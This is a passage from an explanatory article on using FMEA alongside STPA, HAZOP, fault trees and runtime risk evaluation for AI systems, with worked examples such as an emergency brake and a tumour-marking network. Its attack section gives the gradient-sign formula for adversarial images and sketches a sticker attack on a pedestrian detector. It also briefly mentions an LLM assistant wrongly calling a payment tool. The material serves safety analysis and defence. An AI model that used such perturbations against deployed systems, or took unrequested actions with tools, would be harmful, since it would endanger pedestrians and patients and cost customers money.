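# Combining FMEA with other hazard methods for AI systems: design-stage failure analysis and operation-stage risk evaluation

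## What do design-stage analysis and operation-stage evaluation each tell you?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for working out, before a system goes into use, how its parts can fail and what each failure would cause. Engineers fill in a table part by part and change the design where the entries look serious enough. Like other design-stage analyses, FMEA starts from drawings, specifications and the conditions the designers expect. In operation-stage evaluation, people or software estimate the risk by observing the system in use.

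AI components give engineers a reason to combine design-stage analysis with operation-stage evaluation. A camera system that recognises people can work as designed and still miss a worker crouching behind a crate, and designers can't list every such situation in advance. *Assessing the Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Safety* (Berezutskyi, 2025) recommends FMEA for the design of such systems in factories, and a second score for their daily operation that takes into account how long a worker spends near the hazard. Whether combining the two is worth the extra work depends on what people can learn at each stage.

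### The basic terms

A robot lawnmower, for example, has a spinning blade, a motor, a plastic skirt around the blade, and a switch that turns off the motor when someone lifts the machine.

A failure is the loss of a function, such as when the lift switch no longer stops the blade. A failure mode is a specific way that happens, such as the switch staying closed when it should open, or opening too late. Rust on the contacts would be a cause. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard that many later versions of FMEA draw on, separates modes from causes in this way. It also traces the effect of each mode on the item, the assembly above it, and the whole system. A switch stuck closed sends no signal, so the motor keeps its current and the blade turns while a person holds the mower.

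That last state is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm (here, the cut) under some conditions. A hazard can exist without a failure. For example, a mower that is working perfectly is also in a hazardous state when it drives towards a sleeping cat.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a root document for many product-safety standards. A probability of harm means little without a stated exposure, which is the amount of time or use over which the harm could occur. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) measures exposure for aircraft either in continuous time, such as flight hours, or as a count of events, such as taxi operations. For the mower,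 exposure might be hours of mowing with children in the garden.

A barrier is a measure that can stop one event from leading to the next on the path to harm. The skirt and the lift switch are both barriers. The switch is also a part with its own failure modes, and its failure can injure someone only when the mower is picked up.

### Where a trained model strains these terms

The mower could also have a camera and a neural network that detects people, pets and toys so that the mower can steer around them.

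An AI system can label a child in a green raincoat as grass even when its lens is clean, its processor works and its network hasn't changed since the day of sale. Carmakers have a standard for cases of this kind, ISO/PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Berezutskyi says it is important because even a "correctly functioning" AI can be hazardous when conditions fall outside its training. Analysts do list "fails to detect a person" in FMEA tables, but in these cases there is no worn part to inspect or replace.

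The error also depends on the input. A switch with rusted contacts fails no matter who lifts the mower, while the network fails on some images and succeeds on others that look much the same to a person. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that conventional software errors also appear only under specific conditions, but that with machine learning those conditions can be hard to grasp. An engineer can name fog as a condition and estimate how often the output is wrong in it. This is harder to do for deliberate manipulations that fool traffic-sign detectors. A rating of "rare" for a network's error is therefore incomplete without the conditions in which the error is rare.

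Both difficulties arise from the way developers make these models. Developers fit the internal structure to data instead of assembling it from designed parts, and as Touzet and colleagues put it, they lack a complete first-principles blueprint of the result. Classic FMEA works through a parts list, but a network has millions of fitted numbers and no useful parts list. The Department of Defense excluded even ordinary software from its 1980 standard.

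An AI system can also change abruptly during operation, because a software update can replace a network overnight, whereas steel wears slowly and in ways that engineers know well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes what this could mean for RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The EU AI Act requires periodic evaluation of high-risk systems, which may lead operators to retrain their models on newer data, so different models may assess the same inmate at consecutive reviews. If the newer model gives less weight to the things an inmate can change, the score may not reflect real progress. The surroundings can also change while the model stays fixed, as when a mower trained on summer lawns has to work among autumn leaves. Engineers call this difference between a model's training data and the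 data it receives in use distribution shift, and it can raise the model's error rate.

### FMEA and its neighbours

CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency to using the method on AI, traces FMEA to the US military procedure MIL-P-1629 of 1949 and says it reached the car industry through Ford in the mid-1970s. However, Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that writers disagree on who invented FMEA and when. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The core procedure has changed little. For each part or step, a team lists the failure modes, their causes and their effects, and then ranks them, commonly by a risk priority number (RPN) that multiplies ratings for severity, occurrence and detection.

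The value of design-stage failure analysis depends largely on its timing. In 1980, the Department of Defense conceded that the greatest criticism of the method was probably its limited use in improving designs, and blamed analyses that came too late or that a separate group carried out in isolation. For AI, CSIRO adds that the analysis is only as good as the team's expertise, and that a method that works upward from components cannot detect complex ethical failures at the level of the whole system.

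Other design-stage methods approach the same system from different directions:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "late" or "none" to each flow or function and works out what each deviation would cause.
- A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and runs backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of causes that would produce it.
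- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model the system as control loops and look for unsafe control actions, including those where nothing has broken.
- A bow-tie diagram shows the paths from threats through a loss of control to the consequences, with the barriers on each path.

### The two stages, and two meanings of "dynamic"

Operation-stage evaluation takes two quite different forms, so the comparison needs three columns.

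| | Design-stage analysis | Operation-stage evaluation by people | Operation-stage evaluation by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could go wrong with this design, and how badly? | Is the risk still at the level we accepted? | How risky is the situation right now? |
| Who does the work | Engineers, with people who know the task | Safety staff and operators | Runtime monitors and a risk model that engineers built beforehand |
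| Data | Drawings, specifications, test results, expert judgement | Incidents, near misses, barrier failures, hours of use | Sensor readings, weather, traffic, state of the components |
| Time scale | Before release, and again at major changes | After a mission, or every month or year | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Decision | Alter the design, add a barrier, or abandon the idea | Tighten a procedure, restrict use, call for a redesign | Slow down, keep more distance, stop |

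Authors use "dynamic" for both operation-stage columns, and a reader who misses this will misread much of the literature.

In the chemical industry, people began calling for "dynamic" risk assessment because existing assessments went out of date. Villa, Paltrinieri and Cozzani (2015), in *Overview on Dynamic Approaches to Risk Management in Process Facilities*, define the dynamic dimension as the ability to learn from new risk notions, experience and early warnings, and find that many established techniques lack it. In *Towards dynamic risk analysis*, Villa, Paltrinieri and colleagues (2016) explain that newer methods arose because analysts could not update the risk picture in a conventional quantitative assessment. *Foresight in process industry through dynamic risk assessment* (2018) reports that most quantitative methods evaluate risk "in a frozen instant of the system life" and that nobody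 had yet attempted a real implementation of the dynamic alternative. These papers mainly call for an assessment that people revise as evidence comes in, though Villa and her co-authors hoped in 2016 that it would one day support real-time decisions too.

Denney and Pai take a similar approach in aviation. They compute safety measures from an aircraft's most recent mission, or from all its missions so far, and use them to revise its operators' initial risk assessment.

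In the other meaning, software estimates risk while the machine acts. Schneider and colleagues describe a continuous cycle in which the system monitors its situation, assesses the risk of its next action, plans, and carries out the plan. People are far too slow for this, because the control systems of autonomous vehicles and similar machines often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds. In *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for such machines, one risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors that supply its inputs. The practice is still uncommon. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on software that reconfigures itself as conditions change, finds that such systems have largely ignored estimated risk when making decisions. Human designers have traditionally worked out the risk in advance.

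Evidence for one kind of dynamic assessment therefore doesn't support the other. A plant that reviews its risk figures every quarter hasn't shown that software can judge a situation in a millisecond, and a fast calculation may use failure rates that nobody has checked for years.

### Why neither replaces the other

At the design stage, designers can still change almost everything about a machine, but they have to guess almost everything about the circumstances it will operate in. Denney and Pai analyse an aircraft that taxis by itself along the centreline of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The hazard is drifting too far from the line, and the harm to avoid is running off the side. One part of their bow-tie diagram covers taxiing at 25 knots in low visibility on a wet runway at dusk, with no crosswind. For those conditions they place four barriers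 before the hazard, including a runtime monitor and a backup for the perception system, and emergency braking after it, and they rate the risk as falling from medium to low. A designer can add or remove any of these barriers but can't know which conditions the aircraft will meet, so every other combination of weather, light and speed needs its own analysis or a cautious assumption that covers it. The Department of Defense takes a similarly cautious approach by defining severity in terms of the worst potential consequence. A stuck lift switch therefore gets the same severity rating whether the mower is on an empty lawn or in the middle of a birthday party.

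In operation there is less guessing about conditions, because a sensor can register that the runway is wet. But the machine can respond only in ways its design allows. If nobody fitted emergency braking, correctly estimating that the aircraft is about to leave the runway changes very little. A mower that detects fog can slow its blade only if the builders gave the motor a slower setting. The estimate also covers only what someone decided in advance to measure. Schneider and colleagues divide the running assessment into choosing which features of a situation to observe, projecting how they will develop, and rating the result. Each of these steps needs engineering work at design time. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) reviewed hazard methods for systems that reconfigure themselves, some with a run-time phase and some without, and found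 that all of them include a design-time analysis by an established method such as FMEA, fault trees or HAZOP.

Hardly anyone proposes dropping design-stage analysis, but researchers disagree about how far a running risk estimate may relax the caution that designers built in. Schneider and colleagues want to relax it because worst-case assumptions make a machine stop when it could safely continue. A system that estimates its risk as it runs can, when that risk is low, tolerate a fault that would be serious elsewhere. Denney and Pai worry that this can lead to practical drift, in which a system appears safe while it runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. For example, an airport that wants more traffic on a runway might, in clear weather, let aircraft wander a little further from the centreline before the automatic system disengages. If nothing bad happens, the looser limit starts to look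 normal and the airport loosens other limits too.

A record without accidents is weak evidence that risk has not drifted upward. The example's illustrative target is one runway excursion per million taxi operations. At 1,000 operations a day, an airport exactly on target would have its first excursion after nearly three years, on average. If drift had made the risk ten times higher, the average would still be 100 days. To notice drift sooner, people have to count failures of individual barriers, which happen more often than accidents, and they need a design-stage analysis that identifies those barriers.

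The two positions are more similar than they appear, because Schneider and colleagues keep a last layer of defence that engineers build and check by traditional means. Safety depends on that layer, and above it the system uses the running estimate to adjust its behaviour. They have good reason to keep the layer, since the running estimate may itself depend on trained models, and they consider it an open question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

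## How is FMEA applied to an AI component, and which design-stage methods cover its gaps?

An automatic emergency brake slows or stops a car when a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted in time. Suppose one consists of a forward camera, a neural network that finds pedestrians in its images, a radar, a controller that decides when to brake, and the brakes. Engineers can use FMEA to cover much of what might go wrong with this system, but they need other methods for the rest.

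### An FMEA of the pedestrian detector

AIAG, an American industry group, and the VDA, the German carmakers' association, jointly published the car industry's current FMEA handbook in 2019. It divides FMEA into seven steps, which the software company PTC lists as planning, structure analysis, functional analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimization and documentation.

In planning, the team decides what to analyse and under which conditions. In this example, it analyses a pedestrian-detection network on city streets, at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Structure analysis then places the network one level below the car's braking function and one level above the images, the fitted weights and the processor. Next, the team states the network's function in testable terms, such as "report every pedestrian in the car's path from 40 metres away, within a tenth of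 a second". If the team writes only "detect pedestrians", nobody can tell later whether a detection at 15 metres was a failure.

For the failure analysis, the team builds a failure chain. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes this as the failure mode at the level under study, its effect one level up and its cause one level down. The magazine also lists general types of failure mode, and they fit a neural network better than one might expect:

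- Loss of function: the network gives no output.
- Degradation: it finds pedestrians at 15 metres and no longer at 40.
- Intermittent function: it loses the same pedestrian in every third image.
- Partial function: it finds adults and misses children.
- Unintended function: it reports a person where there is only a shadow.

Next, the team records the existing controls and gives three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Severity (S) rates the effect, occurrence (O) rates how often the failure will arise from that cause, and detection (D) rates how likely the controls are to miss the failure. The risk priority number is their product, RPN = S × O × D. Three rows for the brake might look like this, with invented ratings.

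| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a pedestrian late at night | Car hits the pedestrian at reduced speed | Few night images in the training data | Tests on recorded night drives | 9 | 6 | 5 | 270 |
| Briefly reports a pedestrian who isn't there | Warning chime sounds for no reason | Shadows that look like legs | Drivers' complaints | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 |
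| Gives no output | No automatic braking | Overheated processor | Self-test every second, with a warning light | 9 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), a white paper from VDA QMC, the VDA's quality centre, describes optimization as the step in which the team identifies actions, assigns people and deadlines, carries the actions out and confirms that they worked. For the late reports, the team might record more night drives and retrain the network. If new tests show that late reports have become rarer, the team lowers occurrence from 6 to 4 and the RPN falls to 180. Severity stays at 9, because a late report is just as bad when it happens. A row keeps its priority if nobody acts on it, as AIAG (2020) clarified in a list of corrections to the handbook.

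Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through a similar FMEA for hospitals, following a procedure that medical physicists developed for radiotherapy. In their generic example, a network marks possible tumours in a scan and physicians decide on the treatment. Mercolli et al. treat the network as one step in the workflow and reduce its possible failures to three causes. A hardware failure gets an RPN of 5, an unsuitable input 30, and a model that isn't robust 240 (3 × 8 × 10), twice the next highest figure in their tables. They warn against reusing these numbers, which they chose to illustrate the method. The detection score of 10 is deliberately pessimistic because they assume nobody knows anything about the model's robustness.

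Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree, in which a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The hospital can therefore concentrate on the physicians' review and lower the detection rating in a second round. They conclude that even an unreliable model can be part of a safe workflow. That holds as long as the physicians check independently. A physician who has come to trust the tool may look less carefully where it has marked nothing, and the review then protects patients less than it appears to in the fault tree. To avoid depending on the review alone, the researchers propose regular in-house tests with corrupted and deliberately misleading inputs, which would also reveal changes after a software update.

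### Why the risk priority number misleads

In the brake's table, a needless chime has the same RPN as a car hitting a pedestrian, since 5 × 6 × 9 and 9 × 6 × 5 both equal 270. Because the ratings are ranks, an effect rated 9 is worse than one rated 5 but not necessarily 1.8 times as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning.

The hospital example shows the distortion clearly because its scales attach frequencies to the ratings. An occurrence rating of 1 means failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%, at least 500 times as many. A detection rating of 1 means that a failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed, and a 10 means more than a 1 in 5 chance, at least 2,000 times as high. Raising both ratings from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the RPN by 100 but the frequency of unnoticed failures by at least a million. Swapping the two ratings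 also changes the risk without changing the RPN. At the limits of these ranges, an occurrence of 10 with a detection of 1 gives 5 unnoticed failures per million cases (5% × 0.0001), while an occurrence of 1 with a detection of 10 gives 20 (0.01% × 0.2).

Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. A team that acts only on RPNs above 100 would skip a lethal failure rated 10 × 3 × 3 (90) and work on a nuisance rated 2 × 6 × 9 (108).

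Practitioners had a partial remedy long before 2019. Under the previous approach, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). This rule would catch both the late reports and the lethal failure that falls under the threshold. However, it does not distinguish a severity of 8 from a severity of 4 when the RPNs are equal, as with 8 × 5 × 4 and 4 × 5 × 8, which both give 160.

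The 2019 handbook replaces the RPN with tables of Action Priority, as AIAG (2019) announced and the VDA's white paper confirms. A team looks up its three ratings in a table to get a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, the team must find an action or improve the controls when the priority is High, and should do so when it is Medium. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used FMEA standard, introduces the same method. In the brake example, the late reports now rank above the chime.

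Action Priority fixes the arithmetic but still relies on the same ratings, which Mercolli and colleagues admit are often subjective because reliable data are missing. If the 6 for late reports is a guess about night streets that nobody has sampled, the resulting "High" priority is based on a guess. The handbook also contains a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, for which SAE International's standard provides frequency and monitoring rating criteria. Engineers can use this FMEA to rate how often a fault will arise on the road and whether the car's monitors will catch it in time, but these ratings are still predictions made before release.

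### FMEA of the development pipeline

A shortage of night images caused the late reports. It arose outside the car months earlier, when someone decided which data to collect. Factories have a version of FMEA for this kind of cause, called process FMEA, in which the team goes through the steps of production instead of the parts of the product.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc, applied FMEA to the development of a machine-learning model. They divide development into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train model, tune model, analyze model, deploy model, validate model and analyze model feedback. Each step has a function that it can fail to perform. The shortage of night images is a failure of the first step, where an incomplete request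 leads to an incomplete training set. A late request can also leave the model with data from the wrong season. To prevent this, they suggest including constraints in the request, such as place, season, time of day and rainfall.

Their template keeps the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and RPN, and comes with the failure modes, causes and suggested practices filled in. The step "preprocess data" includes these rows.

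| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases | Standardize data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Wrong normalization or scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

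The paper matches the template's cause column to the "effects" column of an ordinary process FMEA. In a recorded talk, Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt calls it the cause column, which fits the entries.

The practices vary in quality. Good records help an engineer trace a bad transformation afterwards but don't make one less likely, and automatic feature engineering doesn't obviously fix wrong scaling. Other rows list more decisive practices. For example, a deployed model may keep learning in use and learn something wrong that nobody has validated. The remedy is to switch off such learning and accept more rounds of testing and deployment.

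Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning engineers typically know these practices already, but use them to fix a drop in performance. A team using the template has to consider them before anything goes wrong. Whether this prevents failures is unknown. The paper leaves a proof of concept to future work and presents the method as one part of a larger safety case.

### Khlaaf's objection

In the talk, Schmitt says the idea behind the method is that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". Khlaaf (2023) gives a reason to doubt this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, where she writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

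Khlaaf's wider objection is to applying hardware safety techniques to AI at all. Engineers developed FMEA for components that fail at random, for example through wear or radiation, at rates they have measured. Software fails systematically, because of faults in its design. If two threads of a program access a shared variable incorrectly, only a design change removes the fault. Khlaaf argues that engineers learn little about such a fault from a failure rate, and even less about a large model whose behaviour nobody specified. Like CSIRO, she also warns that searching for defects in components misses harms caused by the system as a whole.

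This is a strong argument against using FMEA to combine component failure rates into a claim that an AI system is safe, but a weaker one against the FMEA table itself. A team can list failure modes, effects and causes without assuming that any of them is random, and process FMEA already covers wrong settings and human mistakes. Only the occurrence rating needs a frequency, and even a systematic error has one once somebody specifies which inputs the system will meet. For example, a network that can't detect people in dark coats may miss them every time, but how often this happens at night depends on the share of people crossing the road who wear dark coats.

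Khlaaf's proposal to start risk assessments from an operational design domain helps with this. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and developers of self-driving cars already use one. She argues that nobody can evaluate a general-purpose model without one, because such a model has too many possible applications. The scope of the brake's FMEA, which is limited to city streets and 60 km/h, is a small example.

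Mercolli and colleagues offer another reply, which is to assume that the network will fail and build protection around it. They don't need to know why it fails, but they do need something that can catch the error. In a hospital, physicians have time to check a scan themselves, while the brake has to rely on a radar and has perhaps one second to respond.

Khlaaf would keep FMEA as one technique within a more general risk framework, and she names STPA among the additional methods that engineers need for emergent behaviour. She therefore disagrees with the people who apply FMEA to AI mostly about how much other analysis is needed.

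### Combinations of failures

An FMEA team works through its worksheet one row at a time. In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), who work for the carmaker BYD, find FMEA weak on coupling between components, failures with a common cause and conflicts between functions. Fault trees cover some of this gap, because analysts use them to work out which failures have to occur together to cause a given hazard.

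For the brake, the unwanted event could be "no braking for a pedestrian", which might require both the network and the radar to miss the person. If each misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both fail for one in 10,000. Heavy rain can make the misses dependent. Suppose 4% of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain, when each sensor misses one person in five. Both sensors then fail together in at least 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of all encounters, sixteen times the earlier figure, although each may still miss only 1% of pedestrians overall. The analysts have to add rain to the fault tree as a common cause, which they can do only if they think of it. Zhong and colleagues list unknown failures and environmental disturbances among the weaknesses of fault trees.

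### Unsafe behaviour when nothing has failed

Analysts who use STPA first name the losses they want to prevent, here injury to people, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car that is too close to a pedestrian for its speed. Then they draw the control structure. The driver and the brake controller both act on the brakes and receive feedback, which the controller gets from the camera, the radar and the pedals. For each control action, the analysts consider four ways it can be unsafe. For "apply the brakes", the results could be the following.

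| How the action is unsafe | Example for the emergency brake |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The driver's foot rests lightly on the accelerator, so the controller leaves the decision to the driver |
| The controller takes it when it creates a hazard | A plastic bag drifts across a motorway, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry |
| The timing or order is wrong | The controller waits 0.3 seconds for confirming images, and at 50 km/h the car covers another four metres |
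| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The pedestrian is now so close that the camera can't see them, and the controller releases the brakes |

In all four cases, every part may be working to specification. An FMEA team could find some of these cases by treating the controller's decision as a function, but would have no particular reason to consider the driver pressing the accelerator. In the last step of STPA, analysts work out how each unsafe action could occur and write a requirement to prevent it. For example, the controller must disregard light pressure on the accelerator when a collision is less than a second away.

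The control structure can also include the people who build the model. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) survey 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning, and list only two that model development as well as operation. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of development and for the layers inside the network. They tried it on an emergency brake whose software learns by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical reward. Its control structure includes the developer who designs the reward and the simulated scenarios. If the reward heavily penalises harsh braking, for instance, the software could learn to brake late. Qi and colleagues expect analysts who model more control actions to find more unsafe ones, but this also gives analysts more to review and may not improve the analysis.

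Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further towards the organisation around the model. They carried out STPA on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. From this they wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for analysts without training in system safety. The four steps of STPA remain, with some changes:

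- Losses include poor performance and social harms as well as injury. For the image generators, the list begins with loss of creativity and loss of diversity.
- Analysts draw separate diagrams for data collection, for model development and for use. Developers control the data and the architecture but not what the model learns, which limits how useful a diagram of the model alone can be.
- Unsafe control actions fall into three groups: a controller that malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and breakdowns in communication between teams.

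The last group is the furthest from classic FMEA. With the brake, one team might collect images only in cities while the team that trains the network believes the data includes country roads. Both teams do their own work correctly, but an analyst who draws them as controllers can see that no feedback runs between them.

The evidence for PHASE comes from its developers. The lead author did the three analyses, with advice from specialists and checks by her co-authors, and four people tried out a draft of the guideline. The cases show that analysts can apply STPA to very different AI systems, but not what another method would have found. That would require studies that measure how much the results of different methods overlap.

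### Deviations in data and labels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to machine learning in a method called HILLS. Its example is an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera. HILLS applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the model's life cycle and the inside of the model. It adds guide words such as "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label properly).

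On the emergency brake, a team could get these results:

- System: the images reach the network *late*, so the controller works with a position that the pedestrian has already left.
- Life cycle: the labels are *incomplete*, because annotators marked only people who were fully in view. The network then ignores a child half hidden by a parked car.
- Inside the model: feature extraction is *wrong*, because a layer that shrinks the image removes small, distant figures.

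Qi and colleagues call problems on the two lower levels "latent hazards" because a bad label can't hurt anyone until a machine acts on it. They connect the levels by looking for shared guide words. In the robot's case, "no localisation" in the life cycle could explain "no action" in the system. This depends on analysts choosing the same words for related problems, which the researchers consider the ideal case. They also sketch a Bayesian network, using illustrative numbers, that would attach probabilities to the links, but they leave its practical use as an open challenge.

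The bottom level seems the least useful of the three. Its sample remedies include "using deeper layers" and choosing a suitable learning rate, which a competent developer would try anyway. HILLS allows a team to stop before this level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels.

### Unsuitable conditions and misuse

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for systems that are dangerous without being faulty, covers two kinds of cause that FMEA teams easily leave out. One is a performance limit that appears under particular conditions. For example, low sun behind a pedestrian can wash out the image even when the camera and the network work correctly. The other is reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver starting to read messages in traffic after seeing the automatic brake work a few times.

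For the brake, engineers following the standard would produce a list of such conditions, each with the limit it exposes, a countermeasure and a test. They could address the low sun by letting the radar trigger the brakes on its own, and then test the car at sunset. They could also add a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, to address the messages.

STPA is one way for the engineers to find the entries for this list. Zhong and colleagues cite an analysis of adaptive cruise control that followed the standard and used STPA to identify 33 unsafe control actions. They propose rating such actions by severity, exposure to the situation and how well a driver could still control the car, so that analysts search for causes only where the risk justifies it. ISO 21448 also has an annex on the need to analyse the model's training process, but Schmitt and colleagues find that it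 prescribes no specific technique. They offer their FMEA of the pipeline as a technique for this analysis.

### Attack

An occurrence rating makes little sense for a deliberate attack, because an attacker will look for the rare input that makes the network fail and use it every time.

Mercolli and colleagues demonstrated how little this can take. They trained a network to outline the liver in CT scans, using scans of 131 patients, and it did well on test images, with an overlap score of 0.857 where 1 is perfect. Then they altered an image x by a known formula:

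x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓC)

C measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. The gradient ∇ₓC gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the error, and ε is a step so small that a person hardly sees the difference. After this change, the network's outline of the liver became clearly worse. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, but an image made to fool one model often works reasonably well on others, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. Developers can make a model more robust by training it on such altered images, but this requires more computing and sacrifices some accuracy.

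Threat modelling is the usual way to include attackers in the analysis. The team specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, because without limits on these it couldn't claim that any defence is sufficient. For the brake, the attacker might want cars to ignore people at a certain crossing, own a car of the same model to experiment on, and be able to put stickers on street furniture but not change the software. The team can then test printed patterns against the network, and might require that no pattern in the camera image can cancel a radar warning.

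Khlaaf sees a risk in making this the main method. Security specialists protect a system from its surroundings, but a model can harm those surroundings even when no one attacks it, and preventing that harm is the job of safety engineers. She would treat a threat as one kind of hazard within a safety assessment, which the adapted hazard methods allow. HILLS includes the guide word "perturbed" for data tampering, and Qi and colleagues' survey includes several uses of STPA-sec, a security variant of STPA.

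### Change over time

All these methods describe a system as its designers know it at the time of the analysis. Analysts can plan for change, and the ML FMEA includes this under "analyze model feedback". One failure it lists is that nobody collects feedback, so the model's performance drifts unnoticed. The suggested controls are software that detects changes in the data and safety indicators with a fixed range, so that engineers see a problem before it becomes a hazard. Rismani and colleagues also count continued monitoring for new hazards among the benefits of PHASE. For the brake, a team could decide in advance to compare the network's detections with the radar's every week and to investigate if they disagree more often than before. The team can make this plan at the design stage, but only use on the road can show, for example, that electric scooters have become common and that the network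 mistakes their riders for people standing still.

### Language-model systems

Since 2025, researchers have been applying the same methods to software built around large language models, where the component may be a model that another company runs and updates. *STPAI*, a conference paper by Murphy that Schmitt and colleagues cite, had already applied STPA to a chatbot in 2024.

An FMEA team first needs plausible failure modes. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) proposes fifteen for the whole application, including reasoning that drifts over several steps, calls to the wrong tool, and version drift. For example, an assistant that handles refunds could fail by calling the payment function when the customer only asked a question. The effect would be money sent by mistake, and a control might be human approval above a certain sum. Ratings are harder to assign. An occurrence rating for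 such failures would have to rest on evidence about stability, reproducibility or drift, and Vinay finds that existing benchmarks measure knowledge or reasoning and reveal little about these.

A team may therefore prefer techniques that work without probabilities. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists such techniques for systems that use language models, including FMEA, HAZOP, and simple design measures such as dividing a system into compartments and fitting a device that shuts it down quickly.

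Language models can also do part of the analysis. STPA produces many linked entries even for small systems, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests using a model for the repetitive parts to reduce safety engineers' workload and keep the entries consistent. However, a model error could leave a hazard out of the analysis of a car or an infusion pump.

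*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to the analysis tool. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, a validator layer, a mechanism for voting across several outputs, a gate that controls report export, and the on-call engineer. The paper checks for the four kinds of unsafe control action and finds hazards such as unlogged model calls, results from different model versions that nobody can tell apart, and reports emailed while validation errors are still open. Someone could also steer the whole analysis by tampering with the description of the system under study. Each hazard leads to a safety constraint for the tool. For example, to prevent the email hazard, a gate must hold back every report until someone has resolved the errors.

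## How is risk evaluated while an AI system is running?

Even a basic emergency brake evaluates risk while the car is moving. Its controller calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by how fast the gap is closing, and brakes when that time falls below a limit. Newer methods use more information and can do more than brake, but they still observe, estimate the risk, compare it with a limit, and act.

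### From observation to action

The system has to observe both its surroundings and its own condition. For the brake, the surroundings include a wet road or a child on the pavement, and its condition includes a dirty lens or worn brake pads. Schneider and colleagues assess the two separately and then use both results to plan, because a dirty lens is a more serious problem outside a school than on an empty road.

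Many methods estimate the chance of harm but not its severity. *ReSonAte*, for instance, calculates how likely a collision is and leaves a running estimate of severity to future work. PTSR, a score for factories, includes both severity and exposure time.

Someone has to decide what level of risk counts as safe. Schneider and colleagues consider combining many risk factors into one criterion for "safe" an unsolved problem, especially when the system looks ahead over different lengths of time. *CRA* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by camera, rates risk on a continuous scale, with no sharp border between safe and unsafe. The rating depends on an object's properties, its relative motion and the robot's planned route. A robot can use such a scale to slow down gradually, but its designers still have to choose the risk level at which it stops.

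For the last step, *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three kinds of response. The machine can go to a state of minimal risk, as when a car makes a controlled stop or a medical device halts treatment and alerts a clinician. It can switch to a backup, ideally a simpler controller without AI. Or it can continue with reduced performance, as when a car slows down, increases its following distance and asks the driver to take over. The best response depends on the situation, since landing on the spot may be safe for a drone over a field but dangerous over a motorway.

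### Predicting what other road users will do

Time to collision is a weak measure of risk when one car closely follows another at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite even if the cars are two metres apart. It changes only once the front car starts to brake.

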